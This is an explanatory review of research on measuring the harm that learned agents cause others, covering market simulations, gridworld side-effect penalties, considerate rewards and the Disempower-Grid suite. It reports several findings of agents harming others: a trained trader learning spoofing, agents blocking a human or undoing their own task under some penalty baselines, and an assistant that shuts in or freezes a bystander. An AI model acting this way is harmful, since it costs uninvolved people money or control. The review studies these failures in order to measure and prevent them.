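The placebo, a noisy agent, shows how much of the harm is due to targeting. The rest is still harm, because the noisy agent's orders also disturb the order book that the market maker relies on. Compared with a run in which the adversary's place is empty, the market maker loses 33%. The adversary also lost about 50,000 on average, while the average investor's loss shrank from 4,000 to 2,000. The adversary's private difference was therefore negative, as was its externality on the market maker, but its externality on the investors was positive.

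Wah and colleagues ran no placebo, but their two market sizes allow a rough check. In A1 without a market maker, the surplus per investor was 42 to 54 with 25 investors and 56 to 67 with 66. The 41 additional investors raised it by 2 to 26, or well under one unit each if they all contributed equally. A single market maker raised it by 10 to 22. Unless the first few additional investors matter far more than the rest, adding one ordinary investor would produce only a small part of the market maker's benefit.

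### Learned traders and their effect on others

A placebo can also be a weaker version of the trained agent. *Learning Not to Spoof* (Byrd, 2022) used reinforcement learning to train a trader for profit in a simulated market with 1,010 other traders. One version could only buy at the available price, sell or wait. Another could also place buy orders below the current price and cancel them, and it learned something close to spoofing. Spoofing is the illegal practice of placing orders with the intent to cancel them, to create a false impression of demand. Both versions had the same place in the market and learned by the same algorithm, so the difference between them comes from the additional actions.

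The restricted version earned $405 a day and the unrestricted version earned $61,764, a difference of about $61,000 in the agent's own profit. The table gives the average daily profit of each of the other traders.

| Other traders | Number | Beside the restricted version | Beside the unrestricted version | Externality on each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traders who predict prices from the order book | 9 | −1,776 | −756,587 | −754,811 |
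| The fastest trader of that kind | 1 | 2,123 | −214,718 | −216,841 |
| Traders who compare the price with their own valuation | 500 | −32 | 3,413 | +3,445 |
| Traders who make random offers around their own valuation | 500 | 59 | 10,510 | +10,451 |

Profits in this market sum to almost exactly zero, so the externalities sum to roughly minus the trader's gain, or about −$62,000. Far more money was redistributed among the other traders. Ten of them lost a total of about $7.0 million a day, while a thousand others gained about $6.9 million. Byrd suggests that the order-book readers had been exploiting the rest and could no longer do so. An evaluator who recorded only the total or average change in the others' profits would have seen a small loss, while one who recorded only the change for the typical trader would have seen a gain.

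The learned trader's profit was also a poor measure of the harm it did to other traders. With orders of 1,500 units, it earned $120,997 and the nine order-book readers lost $546,697 each. With orders of 2,500 units, it earned about half as much, but their losses rose to $756,587 each.

Byrd then trained further versions using a detector that scores recent actions from 0 to 1 by how closely they resemble spoofing. In the better of these, the average score dropped from 0.755 to 0.043 and the trader still earned $21,871. The nine order-book readers lost $83,964 each, far less than before but 47 times what they lost alongside the restricted version. Checking the trader's behaviour for spoofing would have missed most of this remaining harm.

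Later studies let the other agents learn too. In *Spreads Don't Price a Rival Market Maker's Information*, Oberle, Berriaud and Wattenhofer (2026) trained three competing market makers together. They gave one a private signal about the direction of the next price movement and varied how often the signal was right. They retrained all three at each level of accuracy, in ten independent repetitions. When accuracy rose from 55% to 100%, the informed market maker's payoff rose from 46.9 to 94.5, while each rival's fell from 45.3 to 39.3. The reference is the same agent with an almost worthless signal, so the private difference is +47.6 and the externality on each rival is −6.0, with a standard error of about 1.6.

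The rivals were harmed only at the top of the accuracy range, and at 85% accuracy they still earned 45.9 each. Most of the informed market maker's gain came from avoiding trades just before the price moved against it. A background supply of orders, which represents the rest of the market, took on most of these bad trades. It holds no inventory in the model, so it lost nothing when the price moved. In a real market somebody would bear that loss, and measuring only the two rivals would miss it. The rivals' average spread hardly changed, from 2.62 to 2.59, so here too the shift in who earned what was not visible in the quoted prices.

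Oberle and colleagues used joint training in place of the equilibrium search, then checked how close the result was to an equilibrium. They retrained one uninformed market maker while its opponents stayed fixed. It did not improve when retraining started from its learned strategy, but a market maker trained from a different starting strategy earned 12 to 25 more than the one it replaced. The learned strategies are therefore stable under further training but are not a Nash equilibrium, and other starting points might lead to different payoffs for the rivals.

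A trained trader can also profit while the others benefit. In *When AI Trading Agents Compete* (Jafree, Jain and Firoozye, 2025), a market maker learned to trade beside an investor who splits one large order into small, regular pieces. This trading pushes the price against the investor, and the researchers expected the market maker to exploit that. They measured the investor's cost relative to the starting price, in basis points (hundredths of a percent). Buying cost 7.05 basis points when the investor traded alone and 0.24 beside the market maker, and the market maker's risk-adjusted return nearly quadrupled during these purchases. When the investor sold, the cost fell from 10.36 to 2.31, but the market maker did badly.

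The size of this benefit is uncertain. The investor had 300 seconds when trading alone, but in the tests with the market maker it started halfway through a 300-second session. A shorter order moves the price less, so some of the saving may come from the order's length rather than from the market maker. Jafree and colleagues also trained a market maker without the large order, which could have served as a control. But they measured the investor's costs with this market maker only for a much smaller and slower order, so we can't tell from those figures how much of the saving any market maker would have provided.

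In *Profit equitably*, Dwarakanath, Vyetrenko and Balch (2021) measured whether a market maker treats small traders alike. They varied the market maker's settings and found that the more it earned, the less equal the returns were among small traders who buy or sell once a day. Training a market maker on both profit and equality improved the trade-off. Their measure depends only on how widely the returns are scattered, so a market maker that cost every small trader the same amount would receive a perfect score. Detecting that harm would again require comparing the level of the traders' returns with a reference run.

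## Gridworld tests of side effects: what to compare the agent with

A side effect is a change the agent causes that its task did not call for. If a robot's task is to carry a box across a room, breaking a vase on the way is a side effect. Researchers who train agents to avoid side effects have to decide what would have happened otherwise, as in the market studies. They need this reference at every step of a run because they lower the agent's reward whenever the world departs from it, so a poor reference may lead them to train the agent to do harm. Most of the experiments use gridworlds, which are small simulated worlds of squares where the agent moves one square at a time.

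### Three baselines

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, divide the penalty into a baseline state, which is the reference, and a measure of how far the current state deviates from it. At each step the agent receives

task reward − β × d(current state, baseline state),

where d is the deviation and β is the weight of the penalty. With a suitable weight, the agent can still make changes that its task requires. Making an omelette earns enough to pay for the broken eggs, while walking through a vase only saves a little time.

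The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the run began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had done nothing since the beginning. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had acted as it did until the previous step and then done nothing.

Two gridworlds show how these comparisons differ. Both have a conveyor belt that moves one square after each of the agent's actions. In Sushi, the belt carries a dish to a hungry human, who eats it when it reaches the end. The agent only has to walk to a goal square. In Vase, the belt carries a vase that breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent earns 50 points for taking it off. The table shows what an agent can be penalized for even if it behaves well in both.

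| Baseline | Sushi: the agent leaves the dish alone and the human eats it | Vase: the agent takes the vase off the belt and leaves it there |
|---|---|---|
| Starting state | The eaten sushi | Very little, because the vase is still whole |
| Inaction from the outset | Nothing | The whole vase, at every later step |
| Inaction for one step | Nothing | Taking the vase off, once |

### Relative reachability

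The simplest deviation measure is whether the agent can still get back to the baseline state. It fails in a third gridworld, Box, where a box stands between the agent and its goal. On the shortest route, the agent pushes the box into a corner and can never get it out. On a slightly longer route, it pushes the box to the right and can still move it, but the agent ends up on the other side of the box and can't restore the exact starting position. Both routes therefore get the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter one.

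Krakovna and colleagues therefore proposed relative reachability, which counts how many states the agent can no longer reach. Write R(x; s) for the reachability of state *s* from state *x*. In a world without chance, it is γⁿ if the shortest route takes *n* steps, where γ is a discount factor of at most 1, and it is 0 if no route exists. With |S| states in all,

d = (1/|S|) × Σ_s max(R(baseline; s) − R(current; s), 0).

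Because of the maximum, a state that becomes easier to reach doesn't make up for one that the agent has lost.

As an example with invented state counts, suppose Box has 100 states, the agent can reach all of them at first, and γ is 1. If pushing the box to the right cuts off 10 states and pushing it into the corner cuts off 60, the deviations are 0.1 and 0.6. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), which uses the same grid, gives task scores of 45 for the short route and 43 for the safe one. If the penalty is applied once, the safe route is better when the difference in penalties, 0.5β, exceeds the 2-point difference in task scores, so β must be above 4. In the 2018 experiments, agents with relative reachability took the safe route under all three baselines.

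### Blocking others and undoing the task

In Sushi, the starting-state baseline penalises the agent when the human eats the sushi, because the agent can then no longer reach any state that contains it. This gives the agent a reason to stop the human from eating, and agents trained with relative reachability and this baseline took the dish off the belt. Krakovna and colleagues call this "interference", but "blocking" is clearer here because statisticians use "interference" for something else. Agents with either inaction baseline left the dish alone. Agents with no penalty also left it alone most of the time, so the penalty meant to prevent side effects led to harm to the human when it used the starting-state baseline.

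The inaction baseline fails in Vase because the vase would have broken if the agent had done nothing. Suppose the agent takes the vase off the belt at step 3 of a 20-step run and then loses one point for every step in which the world differs from the baseline. It loses about 17 points if it leaves the vase in safety but only a few if it puts the vase straight back on the belt, and it keeps its 50-point reward either way. In the experiments, agents did put the vase back, which Krakovna and colleagues call offsetting. The agents did not do so when the measure counted only irreversible losses, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and so was not penalized.

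The stepwise baseline avoids both failures. It compares each action with inaction once, when the agent is rewarded for that action, so the agent gains nothing by undoing it later. But a one-step comparison can't detect a delayed effect. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole one step later, and by the time it breaks, the baseline contains a broken vase too. Krakovna and colleagues therefore simulate what would follow from each state if the agent did nothing more, and compare the two futures.

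Even this correction misses some effects. *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an agent that has to open the front door to go to a store. If it leaves the door open, the wind knocks over a vase. The agent is penalized for the predicted breakage when it opens the door, whether or not it closes the door afterwards. Once the door is open, doing nothing leads to a broken vase, so leaving the door open adds no further penalty. The inaction baseline gives the agent a reason to close the door, because it compares the agent's outcome with one where the door was never opened and the vase is whole.

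The 2020 paper therefore recommends the inaction baseline, although the 2018 experiments had favoured the stepwise one. Closing the door also undoes an earlier action, so a baseline that removes every reason to undo actions removes some good reasons too. To stop the agent from putting the rescued vase back, the paper suggests changing the task reward so that it rewards the agent for every step in which the vase is whole.

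Inaction can also be a bad reference when doing nothing leads to a bad outcome. The 2018 paper gives the example of a car on a winding road. If the driving agent does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car never counts as a side effect. Following the road would be a better reference, but a designer has to know the task to choose it.

### Future tasks

The 2020 paper also formally defines blocking. With the task reward set to zero, the agent receives only the reward for avoiding side effects. If some policy then earns more than the baseline policy, such as doing nothing, the agent has an incentive to interfere.

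The paper applies this definition to a new method, which rewards the agent for remaining able to carry out an unknown later task. Each later task *i* consists of reaching one particular state, and F(i) is its probability. If the agent needs N_i steps to get there from its current state, the added reward is

β × Σ_i F(i) γ^(N_i).

The agent receives this sum in full at the end of the run and a fraction 1 − γ of it at each earlier step.

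By itself, this reward leads to blocking. Suppose a world has two states, food uneaten and food eaten, and one possible task for each. If the agent waits, the food gets eaten, but the agent can also prevent that. It can complete either task from "uneaten", but it can't go back from "eaten". If F(s) is the probability of the task that needs state s, blocking earns more reward than waiting whenever F(uneaten) > (1 − γ) F(eaten). With γ = 0.99, this holds unless the task that needs eaten food is at least 100 times as likely as the other.

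The remedy is to imagine a second agent that starts from the state inaction would have produced. A later task gives reward only once both agents have reached its goal, so the smaller of the two agents' values replaces γ^(N_i). Tasks that would have become impossible even if the agent had done nothing therefore add no reward. Krakovna and colleagues prove that in a deterministic environment, no policy gets more of this added reward than the baseline policy. In such an environment, the method gives the same incentives as relative reachability.

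The table shows the average number of unwanted acts per run. In this version of Vase, the vase stands on the shortest path. In the coin grids, boxes stand in the way of two or three coins, and collecting a coin is itself irreversible.

| Added reward | Sushi (blocking) | Vase | Box | Two coins | Three coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| For being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
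| Future tasks, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | not run |
| Future tasks, inaction baseline, estimated by a neural network | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

The exact method ran out of memory on the largest grid. The neural network worked on that grid, but its agents still caused about a third as many side effects as an agent with no added reward.

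Randomness in the environment makes it harder to define what to compare the agent with. Suppose that in 10% of runs a human walks into the room and knocks over a vase. The agent should not stop the human in those runs or break the vase itself in the others. Comparing its behaviour with an average over all runs mixes the two cases. Krakovna and colleagues suggest comparing within a single random seed, as evaluators do with matched seeds, but they don't know how to do this outside a simulation. Comparing case by case also leads to the concept of individual counterfactual harm, which matters in medicine.

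### Side effects of learned and random agents

All these grids are small enough for a designer to know the right behaviour in advance. *Negative Side Effects and AI Agent Indicators* (Burden, Hernández-Orallo and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2021) uses larger, randomly generated grids from a test suite called SafeLife. SafeLife is based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many of their neighbours are alive. The agent has to create living cells in marked places and then reach an exit. Green cells are already on the grid, and the reward doesn't depend on what happens to them.

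The test compares the agent's run with one in which the agent was never present. After the agent's run of *n* steps, the program simulates another 1,000 steps. It also simulates 1,000 + *n* steps from the start without the agent. It then calculates how much "work" it would take to turn one simulation's average pattern of green cells into the other's, and divides that by the number of green cells in the simulation without the agent. The score is 0 if the agent disturbs nothing and 1 if it destroys every green cell.

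Burden and colleagues tested two learning algorithms (DQN and PPO) and an agent that acts at random, in 1,000 runs at each of 13 difficulty settings.

| Agent | Runs passed | Average reward (maximum 1) | Side effect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN, 5 million training steps | 4.3% | 0.272 | 0.229 |
| DQN, 30 million | 29.9% | 0.495 | 0.247 |
| PPO, 5 million | 68.2% | 0.658 | 0.324 |
| PPO, 30 million | 70.9% | 0.695 | 0.243 |
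| Random | 9.7% | 0.181 | 0.688 |

More training raised the reward but didn't consistently reduce side effects. The measured damage again depends on the reference. The most-trained PPO agent caused 0.243 more damage to the green cells than there would have been without it, but 0.445 less than a random agent in its place would have caused.

In the PPO runs, side effects rose as the reward went from 0 to about 0.4, then fell as it approached 1. Burden and colleagues suggest that an agent does the most damage when it has only partly learned the task. An agent that gets no reward may be stuck in a loop, and one that has learned the task finishes quickly.

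Side effects also rose and then fell with the share of the board that the random agent explored, because boards on which an agent explores more than half the squares tend to be very small and to have no green cells to damage. The study used only two board sizes, 10 × 10 for the easiest setting and 15 × 15 for the other twelve, so it provides little evidence about the effect of size itself.

The SafeLife score measures change, whether or not anyone is worse off. The score rises if the agent's actions cause extra green cells to grow, and it can exceed 1. Relative reachability has a different limitation, because it counts only the agent's own options. With γ = 1, an agent that takes the sushi and leaves the human hungry receives no penalty if it can still put the sushi back, because it has lost no reachable state.

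### Rewarding an agent for what others can expect to earn

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, replace the agent's own options with the other agents' expected future return. In the basic set-up, the learning agent finishes first and the others act afterwards, following fixed policies. Until its last step, the learning agent receives α₁ times its own reward. On reaching the final state s′, it receives

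α₁ × own reward + γ × α₂ × F(s′),

where F describes the others' prospects. The weights α₁ and α₂ are called caring coefficients, and an agent with α₂ = 0 ignores everyone else.

The learning agent may not know who will come next or what they will want. It therefore works with a set of possible value functions V, each of which gives the return that somebody can expect from a given state, and a probability P(V) for each. The paper offers three versions of F:

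- the average, Σ P(V) V(s′);
- the worst case, the smallest V(s′) among all the functions with a probability above zero;
- a penalty only for losses, Σ P(V) min(V(s′), V(s₀)), where s₀ is the starting state.

In one of their experiments, several agents want to play with a doll. The learning agent decides where to leave it, and the others lose one point for every step. The invented numbers below, for three equally likely successors, show how the versions differ.

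| Where the agent leaves the doll | Returns of the three others | Average | Worst case | Penalty only for losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where it was | −5, −5, −2 | −4 | −5 | **−4** |
| Near two of them | −1, −1, −7 | **−3** | −7 | −5.67 |
| In the middle | −4, −4, −4 | −4 | **−4** | −4.67 |

The highest value in each of the last three columns is in bold. The results of the real experiment, which had six agents, followed the same pattern. With the average, the doll ended up near the majority, and with the worst case, it ended up closer to the farthest agent. With the penalty for losses, the doll stayed where it was, because moving it would have hurt agent 6.

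A fourth version protects the worst-off agent. It averages over each agent's possible goals and then takes the lowest average, so an unlikely goal can't determine the result on its own, as it can in the worst-case version.

The average needs no baseline, because subtracting a fixed reference value from every option doesn't change which is best. The penalty for losses does need one and uses the starting state, so the agent is again penalized if the others' prospects would have declined anyway. This matters little as long as nobody else acts before the agent has finished.

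### Kitchens, keys and a garden

The conference version, *Be Considerate* (2022), compares the average version with a simplified future-task method, in which the agent values later tasks as if it would do them itself. The table gives the extra steps for the learning agent and then for the next user of a shared kitchen.

| Method | Salad | Peanut | Salt | Cookies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own reward only | 0, can't finish | 0, can't finish | 0, can't finish | 0, 0 |
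| Own future tasks | 1, 0 | 1, can't finish | 1, 1 | 1, −2 |
| Others' expected return | 1, 0 | 2, 0 | 1, 0 | 1, −2 |

The methods lead to different behavior when the next user's needs or abilities differ from the agent's. In Peanut, the next user has an allergy, so the agent must spend two steps disinfecting the kitchen, although one step of cleaning would be enough for the agent itself. In Salt, a tall agent that plans for its own return puts the salt on the top shelf, and the shorter user needs an extra step to get it.

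The 2021 paper also tests two agents that act at the same time and both need a factory's only key to make a box. In this test, the learning agent receives a weighted share of the other agent's expected reward at every step.

| Weight on the other agent | Learning agent | Other agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| Between 0.011 and 1 | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | −33 | −25 | −58 |

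The learning agent leaves with the key if its weight on the other agent's score is below 1/90, or about 0.011, because returning the key lowers its own score by one point and raises the other agent's by 90. If the weight is above 1, the learning agent also lets the other agent go first, which transfers eight points from the learning agent to the other. With that policy as the reference, taking the key away has a private difference of +9 and an externality of −98.

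Putting more weight on other agents does not always improve the outcome. In a version where the agents take turns, high weights led the first agent to carry extra wood to the factory for the second, and their average reward fell. In another grid, one agent loses 20 points whenever somebody walks through its garden. The learning agent walked around the garden when its weight on the owner was 1, but when the weight was 10, it gave up 50 points to build a fence, which forced a third agent to take a longer path.

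### Where the model of the others comes from

The considerate reward depends on P(V), and a value function combines what another agent wants with how it will act. Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues suggest that designers could get this information by observing the environment, running simulations or crowdsourcing, but they don't attempt this in the papers. In most of the experiments, the learning agent knows the others' value function for certain.

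If the distribution is wrong, the agent may fail to help the others or may harm them, as Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge. In the Peanut result, for example, the agent wrongly assumes its successor has no allergy and leaves a kitchen the successor can't use. In another experiment, the agent chooses where to leave the key to a mail room that five others may need. Two of the five can enter the nearest storage room, four can enter the next, and all five can enter a distant common area. If the agent wrongly believed that only the two who can enter the nearest room would come, it would have no reason to walk further, and the other three would be unable to get the key.

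Errors about the other agents' policies also matter. Those policies are fixed in these experiments, but the investors in the simulated stock exchange changed their markups when a market maker arrived. Agents' rewards may also be on different scales, in which case the caring coefficients have to convert between them. Designers need the distribution to train the agent, but an evaluator with a simulator can measure the agent's externality without knowing the distribution.

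*Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (Bussmann, Heinerman and Lehman, 2019) estimates the other agent's value without such a distribution. The learning agent calculates the value it would expect if the two swapped places, and maximises a weighted average of that and its own value. In one test, a robot shares a room with a randomly moving cat, and each can injure the other. Robots that gave the cat more weight injured it less often but did not survive as long, because injuring the cat removed the only danger in the room. The method assumes that both agents want the same things. Bussmann and colleagues note that this can fail, since a robot may earn a reward for plugging itself into a wall but a cat would not.

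### Tests since 2025

*Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) combines a stepwise inaction penalty with a similar estimate of another agent's prospects. Its grid is based on a Chinese story in which a boy smashes a water vat to save a child who has fallen in. In one layout, the trapped person is away from the agent's shortest path. With the side-effect penalty alone, the agent broke no vats and rescued nobody. The stepwise baseline never penalizes doing nothing, so leaving somebody in the vat doesn't count as a side effect. With the term for the other's prospects added, the agent rescued the person in 99.8% of runs.

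But the trapped person never moves, and in the 2026 study that uses Box, the side effects tested are on an object, so neither test shows how an agent's side effects change what another agent can do while both are acting. The Disempower-Grid environments include a bystander who acts, and they measure the bystander's loss of control.

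## Disempower-Grid: an assistant that costs a bystander control

Disempower-Grid is a suite of gridworlds with a user, an assistant and a bystander. The assistant is the focal policy, and it learns to help the user. The bystander is a co-resident that the assistant is not meant to serve. The suite's designers first posted it in November 2025 and revised the study in 2026. They ask whether helping the user reduces the bystander's control over where it can go, an effect they call disempowerment.

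The assistants come from research on how to help people whose goals are unknown. In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) surrounded a simulated human with heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. One assistant tried to infer the human's goal from a list of two that left out the true one, and the human reached the goal in 55% of runs. With another assistant, which tried only to increase the human's control over the environment, the human always reached the goal but took 4.8 steps on average instead of 3.3. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* applies the same principle to language models, and the 18 participants in its study preferred the resulting assistant 78% of the time. The *AvE* grid contains only one human, so it can't be used to test whether such help harms anyone else.

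### Control measured in bits

Empowerment is how much an agent's own actions determine which future states come about. Researchers measure it as mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Effective empowerment is the mutual information between an agent's next *H* actions and the state that results, given how the agent behaves:

effective empowerment = uncertainty about the resulting state − uncertainty that remains once the actions are known.

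Suppose a bystander's next three moves can take it to any of four cells with equal probability, and nothing else affects where it ends up. The uncertainty about its final position is log₂ 4 = 2 bits. Its actions fully determine that position, so its empowerment is also 2 bits. If the assistant then pushes a box into the only exit and leaves the bystander a single cell, the bystander's empowerment falls to log₂ 1 = 0. *Empowerment* (2013) gives the general rule that, in a world without chance, an agent's empowerment is the logarithm of the number of states it can reach. Effective empowerment is lower if the agent's behaviour favours some cells. For example, the same four cells give 1.75 bits if their probabilities are ½, ¼, ⅛ and ⅛.

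*The Geometry of Empowerment* (Ji, Levine and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes effective empowerment from potential empowerment, the most that any behaviour could achieve from a given state. A bystander with a fixed goal that would always take the same three steps from where it stands has zero effective empowerment, even in an open field, because its actions carry no information. The Disempower-Grid researchers therefore calculate empowerment as if the bystander chose its actions at random. They describe the result as a lower bound on the bystander's true effective empowerment, but the bystander in the open field is a counterexample, because its estimate is positive while its effective empowerment is zero. The estimate is a lower bound on potential empowerment, so it describes what the bystander could do rather than what it does.

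Their published procedure simplifies further. It tries each possible first action, lets everyone move at random for the remaining steps, and records the agent's final cell. It then calculates how much information the first action gives about that cell. In a long corridor where every move is one cell left or right, three moves can also lead to four cells. Potential empowerment is 2 bits, while a random sequence of three moves carries 1.81 bits about the final cell and the first move alone carries 0.31. All three figures drop to zero when the agent can't move, but a partial loss of control can look much smaller in one version than in another.

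### Disempowerment and the trade-off behind it

Write E_B(s) for the bystander's empowerment in state *s* and γ for a discount factor, which gives later steps less weight. Over a whole run with assistant policy π, the bystander's discounted empowerment is

J_B(π) = E[Σ_t γ^t E_B(s_t)],

and the disempowerment measure is

D = J_B(reference assistant) − J_B(trained assistant).

A positive D means harm, so D has the opposite sign to the externality. If the bystander has 2 bits at every step of a 50-step run beside the reference assistant and 0 bits beside the trained one, then with γ = 0.99, D is 79 and the externality is −79.

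The researchers' theorem gives the condition for disempowerment: it arises when the assistant systematically selects actions that increase the user's empowerment at the bystander's expense. A standard identity from reinforcement learning makes "systematically" precise. Let A_B(s, a) be the change in the bystander's expected discounted empowerment if the assistant takes action *a* now and then goes back to behaving like the reference. Then

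D = −E[Σ_t γ^t A_B(s_t, a_t)],

where the average is over runs with the trained assistant. The identity holds because one can turn the reference run into the trained run by replacing the assistant's actions one step at a time and adding up the changes. A single bad action doesn't make D positive if later actions make up for it. The assistant's choices have to cost the bystander something on balance, over the states that it actually visits.

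Defining A_U the same way for the user shows where the trade-off comes from. The numbers below are invented and describe an assistant standing in a doorway next to a box. Each column averages zero because the reference picks all four actions equally often.

| Assistant's action | Effect on the user (bits) | Effect on the bystander (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in the doorway | −0.5 | +0.3 |
| Step aside | +0.4 | +0.3 |
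| Push the box left | −0.3 | +0.2 |
| Push the box right, into the hallway | +0.4 | −0.8 |

An assistant trained only to help the user has no incentive to step aside rather than block the hallway. If it learns to push the box right, it adds 0.8 to D, and if it learns to step aside, it subtracts 0.3. In a similar grid in the 2025 version of the study, the assistant pushed a box to its right and shut the bystander in a hallway, although moving aside would have helped the user just as much. The assistant had no information about either human's goal, so it had no incentive to pull the box back.

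### The same layouts with different assistants

For the 2026 revision, the researchers generated 400 layouts on 5 × 5 grids, set *H* to 3, and used an assistant that chooses its actions uniformly at random as the reference. They trained some assistants to maximise the user's empowerment without knowing the user's goal, and others to get the user to a known goal. The assistants had four levels of capability. The weakest can only push boxes next to it, and the next can also pull them. The third has no body and can move any box on the grid. The most capable can also freeze the bystander for four steps.

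The assistant disempowered the bystander in 27% to 96% of layouts, depending on the objective and the capability. The 96% rate was for an assistant that could freeze the bystander. This gap is too large to be explained by chance in the choice of layouts, because even if each rate came from only 100 layouts, its standard error would be at most five percentage points.

When two assistants with the same abilities face the same layouts of walls and boxes and differ only in their objectives, any difference in how often the bystander loses control must come from what the assistants learned to do. A difference between capability levels is harder to interpret, because a new ability changes what is possible in the environment. However, the reference assistant gets the same new ability, so an assistant that could freeze the bystander but acted randomly would have a D of zero. The measured disempowerment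 therefore reflects how the trained assistant uses its abilities.

The percentages describe a selected kind of layout. The generator looks for a starting cell with few free neighbours, puts the user there and places boxes around it, so the assistant nearly always has a box to move. A 5 × 5 grid leaves little room to move it. The researchers say that disempowerment in their earlier layouts needs a bottleneck, such as a hallway that only one character can pass through at a time. The percentages also count each layout equally, however much control the bystander lost in it.

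The 2025 version tested how much the result depended on where the humans' goals were. The researchers kept the walls, boxes and starting positions of the hallway grid and generated 110 layouts by varying the positions of the goals and of a key needed to enter them. They counted a layout as disempowering if the user's empowerment rose and the bystander's fell between the first five rounds of training and the last five. An untrained assistant acts nearly at random, so this is close to a comparison with the random reference. Of the 110 layouts, 106 met the test, compared with about a quarter expected if both changes were independent noise. In the other four, a goal in the hallway kept the assistant from pushing the box there.

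### How the bystander loses control

An assistant with a body can do harm without moving any boxes. If it stops on the bystander's goal, the bystander can't enter.

The assistant can also build a bottleneck, as in the hallway grid. In the 2025 experiments, an assistant that could push boxes but not pull them couldn't undo its mistakes. It helped the user less than one that could do both, but disempowered the bystander to a similar degree. Removing the assistant's body didn't protect the bystander either, because a bodiless assistant can move boxes into the bystander's way from anywhere on the grid.

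In another kind of layout, boxes already trap the bystander. The assistant frees the user and leaves the bystander where it is.

Freezing is the most direct way the assistant takes control from the bystander. A freeze lasts four steps and the measure looks three steps ahead, so a bystander who has just been frozen has zero empowerment. In the 2025 experiment, the assistant was rewarded only for the user's empowerment, but it learned to freeze the bystander and did so more often as training went on. A likely reason is that a moving bystander makes the results of the user's actions less predictable. Suppose the user can either stay put or step into a cell that the bystander occupies a quarter of the time. If the user chooses at random, its choice gives 0.55 bits of information about where it ends up. If the bystander is frozen somewhere else, the same choice gives one bit.

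### When failing to help counts as harm

When the bystander is trapped, the measure depends heavily on using a randomly moving assistant as the reference. A random assistant sometimes moves boxes in a way that lets the bystander out. The trained assistant doesn't, so the bystander has less control on average with the trained assistant, and D is positive. A motionless reference, like the inaction baselines for side effects, would also leave the bystander trapped, and D would be zero. The table gives an example with invented numbers, in average bits per step.

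| | Motionless assistant | Random assistant | Trained assistant | D against random | D against motionless |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The trained assistant ignores a trapped bystander | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
| The trained assistant shuts a free bystander in | 2 | 1.8 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 1.5 |

Someone choosing an assistant for a shared building may well count a missed rescue as a loss, because the bystander would have been better off with the random assistant. It is harder to say that the trained assistant wronged the bystander. The random assistant wasn't trying to help, and there is no obvious reason its accidental rescues should set the standard for what a bystander can expect. Someone who thinks a capable assistant ought to free trapped strangers would need a more demanding reference than either of these, such as an assistant that tries to help everyone.

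A random reference can hide harm as well, because a random assistant that can freeze the bystander will sometimes do so. If one action in ten is a freeze, the bystander is immobile about 34% of the time, since a single freeze in the last four steps is enough. Comparing the trained assistant with this reference doesn't count immobility up to that rate as harm. The 96% figure is more striking than it looks, because the random assistant already harmed the bystander.

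Reporting both references would separate the two kinds of harm, much as the placebo trader did in the simulated market. In the first row of the table, the whole 0.6 comes from the difference between the two references. In the second, the trained assistant harms the bystander by 1.5, but comparing it with the random assistant hides 0.2 of that, because the random assistant also does some harm through clumsiness. The extra runs would take little time, because a motionless assistant needs no training and training a real one on a single layout takes about three minutes on one graphics card.

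### A bystander who does not learn

The bystander's policy stays fixed while the assistant learns. In the revised study, both humans follow a path-planning algorithm that looks for a short route to the goal. This planner can account for a box's current position, but it never learns to leave the hallway early or to keep away from the assistant. The experiments therefore measure the harm to people who haven't adjusted to the assistant, and the total effect could be smaller or larger once they do.

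In the 2025 version, the bystander may have lost some reward beside the trained assistant because that partner was unfamiliar. The researchers first trained the two humans by reinforcement learning beside a random assistant, which also served as the reference, then froze the humans' policies and trained the assistant. The bystander's empowerment is less open to this objection, because the calculation ignores its learned policy and assumes that it moves at random. The path planner in the revised study removes the problem, since it has never trained with any assistant.

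### Empowerment or reward

In Disempower-Grid, a human gets a reward of 1 for reaching its goal and 0 otherwise, so the researchers could have measured harm by the bystander's reward alone. That measure can give a different result from empowerment. Suppose the bystander can reach four cells, one of which is its goal. If the assistant stands on the goal, the bystander can still reach three cells, so it loses log₂ 4 − log₂ 3 = 0.42 bits, about a fifth of its empowerment, but it gets no reward. If the assistant instead walls off the other three cells, the bystander loses all its empowerment but still gets its full reward.

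An evaluator can measure empowerment without knowing what the bystander wants, and the measure also captures losses that haven't mattered yet. Goals in the suite can reappear in other places, so a bystander who is shut in beside today's goal may be unable to reach tomorrow's. For worlds with a finite number of states, Ji and colleagues prove that if every direction of reward is equally likely, a state with high potential empowerment guarantees the agent some ability to adapt to whatever reward it is later given. The guarantee fails if some directions are more likely than others. It also fails in continuous worlds, where a state can offer unlimited empowerment but almost no advantage in reward.

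Heitzig and Potham (2026) object in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* that empowerment is not clearly connected to the ability to attain goals, which they consider a key part of power. Their alternative measures, for each goal a person might have, how likely the person would be to attain it if they tried. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) show in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* how far the two measures can diverge. In their example, a person has three steps and one of four possible goals, and an assistant decides what the person can influence.

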